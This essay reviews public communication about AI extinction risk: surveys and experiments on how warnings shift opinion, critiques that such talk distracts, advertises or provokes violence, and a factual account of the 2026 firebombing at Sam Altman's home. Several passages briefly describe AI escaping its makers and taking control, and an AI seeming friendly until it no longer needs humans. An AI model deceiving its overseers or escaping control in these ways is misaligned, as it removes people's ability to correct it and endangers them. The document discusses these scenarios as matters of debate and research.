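One argument between experts shows that the same survey answers can support opposite headlines. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked experts when superintelligence would arrive. Most chose "more than 25 years", which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he concluded that they didn't consider it a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, replied that he could just as easily have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

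Both sides also accuse each other of drawing a false analogy between human nature and computers. A sceptic quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that most AI doomsday prophecies rest on this analogy. The article responded that safety researchers constantly warn against it, and that many of them worry because an AI's mind might be so unlike ours.

Anyone who has read the catastrophe argument can correct a mistake about what it claims. It is a myth that the argument requires conscious robots, whether or not the argument is right. Claims about present facts can also be corrected. In 2018 Steven Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. This was false, as Baum's list of 45 projects shows.

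Forecasts are different, because nobody can look up the answer. AI Myths can give reasons for doubting that superintelligence is coming soon, but calling the forecast a myth claims more than those reasons can prove. Russell overreaches in the same way when he writes in *Human Compatible* that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligence would be a serious risk. Expertise doesn't settle the matter either, since many of the safety researchers who know the argument best chose the field because they already believed it, and the engineers who know today's systems best may have careers to protect.

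Baum himself does not clearly separate error from disagreement. He defines misinformation to include anything later found to be false, so one side of every honest scientific dispute would be spreading it. He also counts Pinker's remark that the concept of AGI is "barely coherent" as clearly false, because AGI has a journal and a professional society. Astrology also has both, so they don't show that a concept is coherent.

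### Is it better to prevent a myth or correct it?

Baum's main advice is to stop misinformation before it spreads, because it is so hard to forget. In one type of experiment, psychologists told people a story about a fire that started in volatile chemicals, then explained that there had been no chemicals. People accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

He suggests several ways to prevent myths about superintelligence:

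- Teach prominent people who comment on AI without specialising in superintelligence, as climate scientists have done with television weather forecasters.
- Make errors embarrassing. When researchers warned randomly chosen American state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations, those legislators made fewer false statements.
- Give journalists who want two sides a question that really has two, such as how far governments should regulate AI.
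- Press AI companies to be accurate, since tobacco companies spent decades misleading the public about their own product.

Baum admits that these ideas are more speculative than his advice on correction, because few people have studied prevention. The second idea is also risky. Baum proposes spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", but Pinker has given reasons for his views, and mocking him wouldn't answer them, though Baum warns that public criticism can damage relationships and that professional contrarians may enjoy it.

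Once a myth has spread, Baum recommends explaining in full why it is wrong and what is true. A review of many classroom studies found that this was the most effective way to correct misconceptions about science. He also suggests starting with something the listener values. For example, a computer scientist who worries about AI's reputation might be more willing to listen after hearing that the field has done a lot of good.

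Baum's advice to avoid saying "X is false" has held up less well. He relied on studies of a "backfire effect", in which hearing a myth again, even from someone denying it, makes people remember the myth and forget the denial. Later experiments mostly failed to find this effect. By 2020 leading misinformation researchers, including Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, whose earlier work Baum cites, were saying that fear of it should not stop people from correcting myths. They advised stating the myth once, with a warning that it is false, then explaining the truth. Repeating a myth without correcting it can still make it more believable.

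The Future of Life Institute's list largely follows this later advice, because it explains each myth instead of just denying it. The robot pictures go against the advice, because everyone who glances at the page sees the myth repeated, but only those who read the article see the correction.

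## Tests of what explanations do to public opinion

Since 2022 several groups have tried to measure whether explanations change people's views of AI risk, usually by asking them how dangerous they think AI is before and after they read, watch or hear one. Most of these tests are small, and people who campaign about AI risk ran several of them.

### What a short warning does

One of the earliest tests appears in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* of March 2023. The Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns for public awareness of threats to human survival, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of ten groups of 50 read one article or watched one video, such as a 500-word explanation from Vox or a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race.

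Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, both before and after reading an article or watching a video. The Observatory counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. Between 26 and 64 per cent did so, depending on the article or video. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it by about 4.8 points more than articles, but the videos also had different content, so the medium may not be the reason.

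The main weakness is the lack of a control group. People who have just watched a warning about AI will probably think of AI when asked to list dangers, whether or not the warning convinced them. The count of "more aware" people also included everyone who moved up and ignored everyone who moved down. If half the participants had changed their answers at random, about a quarter of all participants would have counted as more aware.

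In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, 50 per item. One was Yudkowsky's TIME article from the month before.

| Item | Average rise in stated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
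| The Economist, *How to stop AI going rogue* | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video about the White House | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article about Hinton | about 4 points | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article, which told readers that everyone on Earth would die, raised the average estimate more than anything else. The Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from sources people trust. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox. But the two TIME articles had very different effects on the estimates, so trust in the outlet can't fully explain the results. Otto Barten, who co-wrote the less effective one, runs the Observatory. A few people can also change the average noticeably, because in a group of only 50, three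 who go from 10 to 90 per cent raise it by almost five points.

The Fox video was called *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, so it may well show Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre. If it does, viewers gave a higher chance of extinction after watching people laugh at the idea. But their concern rose less than with any other item, and the median estimate moved little, which suggests that a few viewers with large increases produced most of the rise.

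### Arguments, objections and a joke about music

The Observatory tested news items, which mix reasons with famous names and alarming pictures. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal attempt to test the reasons alone. The group questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again.

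In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 didn't change them, which surprised the researchers. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall, so the counterarguments had probably caused the decreases.

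Some of the objections in AI Impacts' published list are good, but others are rather odd, such as the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles yet don't obviously dominate them. A commenter called the selection "consistently bad" and thought the researchers hadn't been talking to good critics. If he was right, a weak objection can be enough to cancel an argument's effect, at least on somebody who reads both in a couple of minutes. But only 40 people took part in this round.

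In the main round, without counterarguments, 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent gave the same answer twice. The average rose by about 1.3 points. This is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. If 175 people each raised or lowered their estimates at random, the split would be at least as uneven as 100 to 75 about 7 per cent of the time.

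The answers also depended on how people entered them. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 per cent. Those with a slider changed their answers most often, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. One of the researchers suspected that buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable. The overall average was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent, but neither figure means much if it depends on the form used.

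AI Impacts also included a fake argument. Like the others, it opened as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates, but the researchers still took the result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. Inattention could also explain it, since people who take surveys for money have little reason to read closely. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

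The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly, most famously in the 2023 statement on extinction. As one commenter pointed out, participants were told that experts put the risk at up to about 5 per cent, and many had started with a higher number, so they may have moved towards the experts.

A control group would show how much people's answers differ when they haven't read a warning. A master's student at Oxford who posts as Johanna used one in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to the control group or to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe, which were fearful, hopeful or mixed in tone. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was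 a third of the control group's.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers also found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause the most. Johanna urges caution about these results because she tested too many things without clear hypotheses and has not published the dissertation. She also used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles may have caused the differences. Still, because she assigned participants at random, her study is better evidence than the Observatory's that a short text can raise concern.

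### What people say they would act on

People who think a danger is more likely don't necessarily do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages, so every message was shown about 3,500 times.

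Jobs did best, followed by children, while weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows well which messages people prefer, but it doesn't measure how many people would act on any of them. The extinction messages could be fairly persuasive and still rank last, and the jobs messages could lead almost nobody to act even if they ranked first. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people care deeply about their jobs but rarely connect the risk to those jobs with political action, because they see retraining as their own responsibility.

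Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. A couple of poor sentences about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way, though Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the theme matters more than how a message presents it.

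They give three psychological reasons why extinction might be a weak theme. The first is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make us so anxious that we dismiss them and hold more tightly to what we already believe. A blunt message that everyone will die would then be easy to reject for the same reason that it attracts attention.

The second is exponential growth bias, our habit of underestimating how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. The settlers in Alexander's Mars example would make this mistake if they waited for the planet to look crowded. Someone who makes the same mistake about AI will find a scenario of very rapid progress unrealistic.

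The third is that people have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low for years, with a small peak when the 2023 statement appeared.

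Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to warnings about AI. Mortality avoidance also fits their own results badly. The themes of harm to children and weapons of mass destruction both did better than extinction, even though they remind people of death too. When people in the focus groups gave examples of harm to children, they named teenagers who had died. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which was very blunt about death, raised the Observatory's estimates more than any other item. Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing the theory's main result. A large project called Many Labs 4 failed to do so, though the theory's defenders dispute how the project tested it.

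Exponential growth bias can't explain why people reject a short message that doesn't mention growth. The third explanation is the most plausible, because people seem to respond to harms they can picture happening to them. But the experiments the paper cites for it showed that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, not that they become more likely to sign a petition.

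*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, because it affected public opinion even though no such war had taken place. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the audience knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities. If they are right, people may find an AI catastrophe easier to imagine after a smaller AI disaster.

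They advise campaigning on jobs and children first, then using that support to win safety testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, all of which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign could achieve only age limits on chatbots.

### A book with a frightening title

The blunt message they had in mind was the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is as alarming as the words Doocy read out at the White House, but it includes the condition he left out.

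The book is for readers new to the argument, and much of it is meant to make the conclusion sound less absurd. It begins with Yudkowsky's comparison between training and evolution, but uses a familiar product instead of the paperclips. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, but we then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

Yudkowsky and Soares also try to explain how they can be confident about the ending without knowing what will happen on the way. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them at chess, even though they can't predict its moves. For weapons we can't imagine, their example is an Aztec soldier watching Spanish ships arrive. A stick that kills whoever it points at would have sounded like magic to him, but the Spaniards had guns. Part of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes from its makers and gradually takes control.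 They present this as one way things could go, not as a prediction.

These comparisons share a weakness with most of the experts' comparisons. The Aztec example shows that a strange weapon can be real, but not that a particular one is likely. The book also contains many fables, including one about intelligent birds who care whether the number of stones in a nest is prime, and these may not win over a reader who already finds the subject silly.

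Reviewers disagreed about whether it worked. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it readable but rejected the argument, and would rather leave superintelligence to science fiction. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared following its digressions to being locked in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms for the first time. Clara Collier complained in Asterisk, a magazine that takes AI risk seriously, that the argument depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly and that the book does too little to defend this assumption.

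Marche's joke is about how Yudkowsky and Soares write, so it would be just as funny if they were right. Collier's complaint is a reason to doubt their argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need to answer it.

### An evening at Harvard

Soares spoke about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent another 35 answering questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections, including that AI trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI.

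*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed the same survey before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

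The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, so the median could only stay the same or jump by a whole range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. If we take the middle of each range, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, about the same increase as in the Observatory's first study.

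People who knew less about the subject moved more. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

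Only two of the experts changed their views, so the survey is weak evidence that experts see through the argument. It also asked about familiarity only at the end, after an hour with Soares that might have changed people's idea of how much they had known beforehand. The gap between the other groups is more convincing. It could mean that newcomers learned something, or that they were easier to impress because they hadn't yet heard the best replies to the argument.

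The test's main weakness is the audience. People who attend a talk on a book with this title are unlikely to be typical, and their average estimate was already about three times the average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The researchers, however, weren't told to assume that companies would face no interference. The test also had no control group. Kestin and Soares, the two people on stage, also wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that the audience may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously.

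### Why the results seem to conflict

In these tests, the catastrophe argument seems to persuade a Harvard audience, barely affect people in an online survey, and come last when campaigners compare it with other messages. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the tests measured different things.

Trippenbach and colleagues didn't ask whether extinction was likely, so their result doesn't contradict the Observatory's or show that people disbelieve the warning. After reading an article, a mother may raise her estimate of the chance of extinction from 10 to 20 per cent and still be more willing to sign a petition about chatbots and children than one about extinction, because she can see what the petition about chatbots would achieve.

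The difference between the AI Impacts survey and the Harvard event is harder to explain, because both measured belief. The Harvard audience had chosen to come and spent about an hour on the argument, while the survey participants were paid to read a few lines. Soares could also answer each objection as Kestin raised it, whereas the survey listed objections without replies. A commenter on the survey suggested adding a reply to each one, which would show whether people had lowered their estimates because the objections were good or just because they were shown some.

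Nearly all of these tests are weakened by asking the same question twice in one sitting, because people who have just heard a warning can guess which way the organisers hope their second answer will go. Johanna's control group shows that her articles made a difference, but even her readers could tell what they were meant to think. None of these tests included a follow-up weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it didn't check whether its own did.

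A more basic limitation is that the tests record whether people became more worried, but hardly measure whether they understood the argument better. If someone left the Harvard talk more worried because he now thought AI would come to hate us, the survey would still record a rise in worry. AI Impacts did ask participants whether they understood the argument, but people who have misunderstood something usually think they have understood it. A better test would ask participants to say in their own words why a superintelligence might be dangerous, both before and after an explanation.

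### Newer tests and plainer words

The most recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), offers a little evidence on this. It had 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, participants took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data fitted a change in opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. Unlike most of the earlier tests, this one excluded people who failed a reading test.

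The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the catastrophe argument. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of that change may come from the questions. They compared readers of the Doomsday packet only with those readers' own earlier answers, so this test has no control group either.

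The other 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these articles described AI in human terms, with statements such as that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other half described the same things in mechanical terms. After one reading, the choice of wording made little or no difference to most of the answers. Critics worry that describing AI in human terms gives people a false picture of it, and it may still do so over years.

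Readers of the Doomsday packet later described a chatbot conversation in more human-like terms. This would matter if warnings about AI encourage people to imagine a machine with feelings. The paper calls the evidence strong, but its figure is slightly lower than another that it calls weak, so the finding is best treated as tentative.

None of these tests compares the paperclip story, or the AI that takes over the Earth to get more computers, with a plainer version of the same warning. Neither scenario appears in the ten real arguments in the AI Impacts survey. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human problems, such as people using AI to build dangerous weapons or events moving too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a new and more capable species raised them almost as much. This order fits the idea that strangeness reduces support, but only about 45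 people read each argument, so a second survey could easily produce a different order.

In a pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people a three-minute explanation of superintelligence that used a plainer example than paperclips. It drew on Ajeya Cotra's comparison with a child who inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't easily tell an honest manager from one who only seems honest. Afterwards 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace the paperclip example, but the study can't show that the child example works better because no second group read about paperclips.

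Campaigners are also trying to combine the themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested separately. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August in which people reacted to messages as they heard them. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophes. Focus groups can't measure how many people such a message would persuade. But present and future dangers don't have to compete for attention, and an experiment by the University of Zurich also found that warnings of catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about present harms.

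Much of the newest effort goes into video. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single collaboration with a paid YouTuber got 1.6 million. 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* reports that both videos passed a million views, and that people watched about a third of a video on average. Videos can therefore reach far more people than a lecture, but these figures don't measure what viewers believed afterwards. The Observatory's first study measured this for a few short clips. For full-length films, the best evidence comes from other subjects. For example, one study found that *An Inconvenient Truth* made viewers more concerned about climate change.

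Events may be changing opinion more than any of these explanations. For *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory again asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, this time without showing them anything first. In December 2022, 7 per cent of its American participants named AI, robots or computers. The share was 24 per cent by December 2025 and 34 per cent after the summer of 2026. The Observatory calls this a rough measure, since it questions about 300 people at a time and some don't take the question seriously. It thinks the latest rise may be due to faster progress in AI and to the news about AI agents escaping human control.

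## Whether talk of extinction distorts the debate on AI

Some critics consider it bad news that more Americans now name AI as a threat to human survival. They say that talk of extinction advertises AI companies, drives people to violence, or distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as fraud, bias, job loss and deepfakes. Even if true, these charges would not undermine any premise of the catastrophe argument, because they concern the effects of repeating it. But a true warning can still do harm, as when a theatre audience, warned of a real fire, tramples people on the way out.

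### Does it crowd out present harms?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest case for the first charge in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema. Three of the four teach at Canadian universities, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google Research. They accept that extinction is possible and would keep some research on it, but they reject the claim in that year's one-sentence statement that it should be a "global priority". They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one danger can't go to another. A parliament busy with superintelligence may therefore never get round to dealing with facial recognition or faked videos.

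Rules written for one danger can also make another harder to deal with. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download might make a rogue AI less likely, but outsiders would find it harder to inspect the models, and a few companies might dominate the market. This argument is more convincing than the general point about attention because it identifies a real trade-off. But the ban might also reduce some present harms, for example by making deepfake pornography harder to produce.

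Whether extinction deserves priority depends heavily on how likely it is, and Richards and colleagues think it extremely unlikely. They compare the warning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so avoiding it always takes priority. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who says that the slightest chance of extinction outweighs everything else, but a poor one to someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Most of us would take seriously a 5 per cent chance of dying, without assuming that death is an infinite loss.

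They also ask why people who believe the warning don't want to outlaw AI chips and bomb data centres. They expected most AI researchers to recoil from these measures, and most of them probably would, but Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in TIME that spring.

Richards and colleagues think extinction is unlikely mainly because AI depends on people to mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. They see each step towards automating this work as a checkpoint at which people could intervene, and all of it would have to be automated before AI could do without us. This is a strong objection to premise 4 if the catastrophe is supposed to happen soon. It is weaker over a longer period, because an AI could have a reason to seem friendly until it no longer needed us. People would also have to notice each checkpoint and agree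 to stop there, and working out how to do that is part of the work on extinction risk.

The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction is older than ChatGPT and comes from several political directions. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study, one expert said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to discuss but don't show that it poses the greatest risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later said policymakers shouldn't let exaggerated fears about human survival distract them. The Lords committee didn't rule out a catastrophe, however. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* column calls on policymakers to protect civil rights instead of worrying about "sci-fi fantasies", but also opposes more red tape for AI companies.

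In October 2026 an article in Arc Digital repeated the charge, after a month in which an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. It added that governments already have proven ways of dealing with disruptive technology, and that the apocalypse is a useful distraction for anybody who doesn't want them used. Some people may have that motive, but talk of extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since Johanna's articles made readers more willing to support it.

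### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five, with their opening lines, about either the catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

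The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, or to be capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
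| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Are they likely within ten years? (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Are they likely within ten years? (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big would their impact be? (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How big would their impact be? (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three would seem to be confirmed by luck.

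If talk of extinction distracted people, most of the changes would be negative. Only one is, a fall in the second study that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third study, a larger group answered the same question, and the result was a slight rise. The earlier fall was therefore probably due to chance, though it is the one result a critic could fairly cite.

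Participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophe. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Either they didn't take catastrophe very seriously or the scale was too short, since someone who rates job losses 9 out of 10 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers care less about present harms. But the control group saw no headlines, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. Readers then don't learn about the software, even if the extinction story has no effect on their opinion of it. People can also rate every danger highly, but a government has to divide its budget among them. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks, which forced them to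 choose, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

### Laws, money and experts

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects the political agenda, funding, the use of experts' time, or regulation, which were the effects that worried Richards and colleagues most.

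Politicians certainly spent some time on the risk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which responds to a Nature editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", notes that in 2023 the question reached the White House, Downing Street and the President's lectern in the European Parliament. That November the British government held a summit on AI safety. But this doesn't show that politicians spent less time on present harms as a result.

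Discussion of extinction and discussion of AI's present dangers can also draw attention to each other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites pieces that Nature, the Guardian and MIT Technology Review ran in 2023, urging people to think about present dangers instead of extinction. These critics would have had less to respond to if no one had been talking about extinction.

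Official documents can also address both present and future problems. *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), a review of 200 sets of guidelines for governing AI, sorts them by whether they deal with present problems, hypothetical future ones such as superintelligence, or both. But guidelines are easy to write, and a review from 2023 can provide little evidence about the effect of that year's warnings.

A better test would use changes in how much people talk about extinction. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on from the subject since 2023. By October, according to Arc Digital, the subject had gone mainstream. If the charge is right, grants, laws and news coverage should have shifted towards present harms in the years when people talked about extinction less, and should shift away from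 them now. Researchers would have to allow for other changes, including those in AI itself, and check that people really did talk about extinction less in those years, since awareness of the danger rose over the same period in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys.

### Is it advertising?

The second charge starts from the fact that some people who warn about superintelligence are also trying to build it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as examples, and calls this "politics masked as predictions". A Religion News Service article that draws on the AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna explains that a warning could help sales because enthusiasts see a machine that might kill everyone as above all powerful, and therefore worth investing in.

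Hoes and Gilardi's experiments offer slight support for this, because headlines about catastrophe made AI seem more capable of causing one. But people who think AI could kill them won't necessarily want to buy it, and companies don't usually advertise that their products are dangerous. Investors may react differently from customers, since they could make money from a dangerous product.

Even if the warnings do help sales, executives may sincerely believe them. Their behaviour is better evidence of what they believe.

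| Evidence | For the charge | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Executives warn mainly when they are raising money or launching a product | They gave the same warning before they had anything to sell |
| Lobbying | They warn in public but fight binding safety rules in private | They support rules that would cost them more than their rivals |
| Cost | They go on as before | They delay a profitable product while rivals carry on |

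The charge that talk of extinction is advertising for AI companies can't explain where the argument came from. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about extinction years before companies were selling chatbots, and Yudkowsky now wants to shut much of the industry down. At most, the charge explains why executives repeat the argument, but not why none of Meta's executives signed the 2023 statement, since signing would have been free advertising for Meta too.

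Lobbying is hard to interpret, because a company can support regulation for selfish reasons. The Spectator Australia column makes the usual objection that red tape favours large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over start-ups. A company that asks for licences and paperwork may therefore be protecting itself from competition. Its concern would be more convincing if it supported a limit on the largest training runs, since that would restrict large companies but not small rivals, which don't do runs of that size.

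Arc Digital reports that heads of AI companies have called for a collective slowdown. This is weak evidence that they are sincere, because the call is easy to make and no company would fall behind its rivals if they all slowed down together. A company that held back a finished product by itself would give up much more, but even then it might only be protecting its business, which an escaped AI could ruin.

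An executive who really fears extinction may still build AI because he believes that a less careful company would take the lead if his stopped. That reasoning is convenient for him, but it could be sincere. The charge that talk of extinction is advertising is a good reason to discount what executives say about the danger, but not what Hinton, Bengio or the academics who have reached similar conclusions say, unless they too have something to sell.

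### Does it encourage violence?

Abrams (2026) makes the third charge in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, arguing that people who think the end is near will take greater risks and tolerate more extreme acts because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. She notes that the Islamic State and some white supremacists have used visions of the end to recruit and to justify killing. Her main example involving AI is an attack on Altman's home.

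According to Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. the man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. One part of the document was about "our impending extinction". Another said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors.

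Some news reports got details wrong. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) and Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) both say that Moreno-Gama is charged with possessing an unregistered gun. The complaint mentions no gun, but American law counts a firebomb as a firearm. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* says that federal authorities were calling the attack domestic terrorism. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the prosecutor says he will treat it as terrorism if the evidence shows that Moreno-Gama was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox LA's report omits this condition, just as Yudkowsky's was omitted in the White House briefing room.

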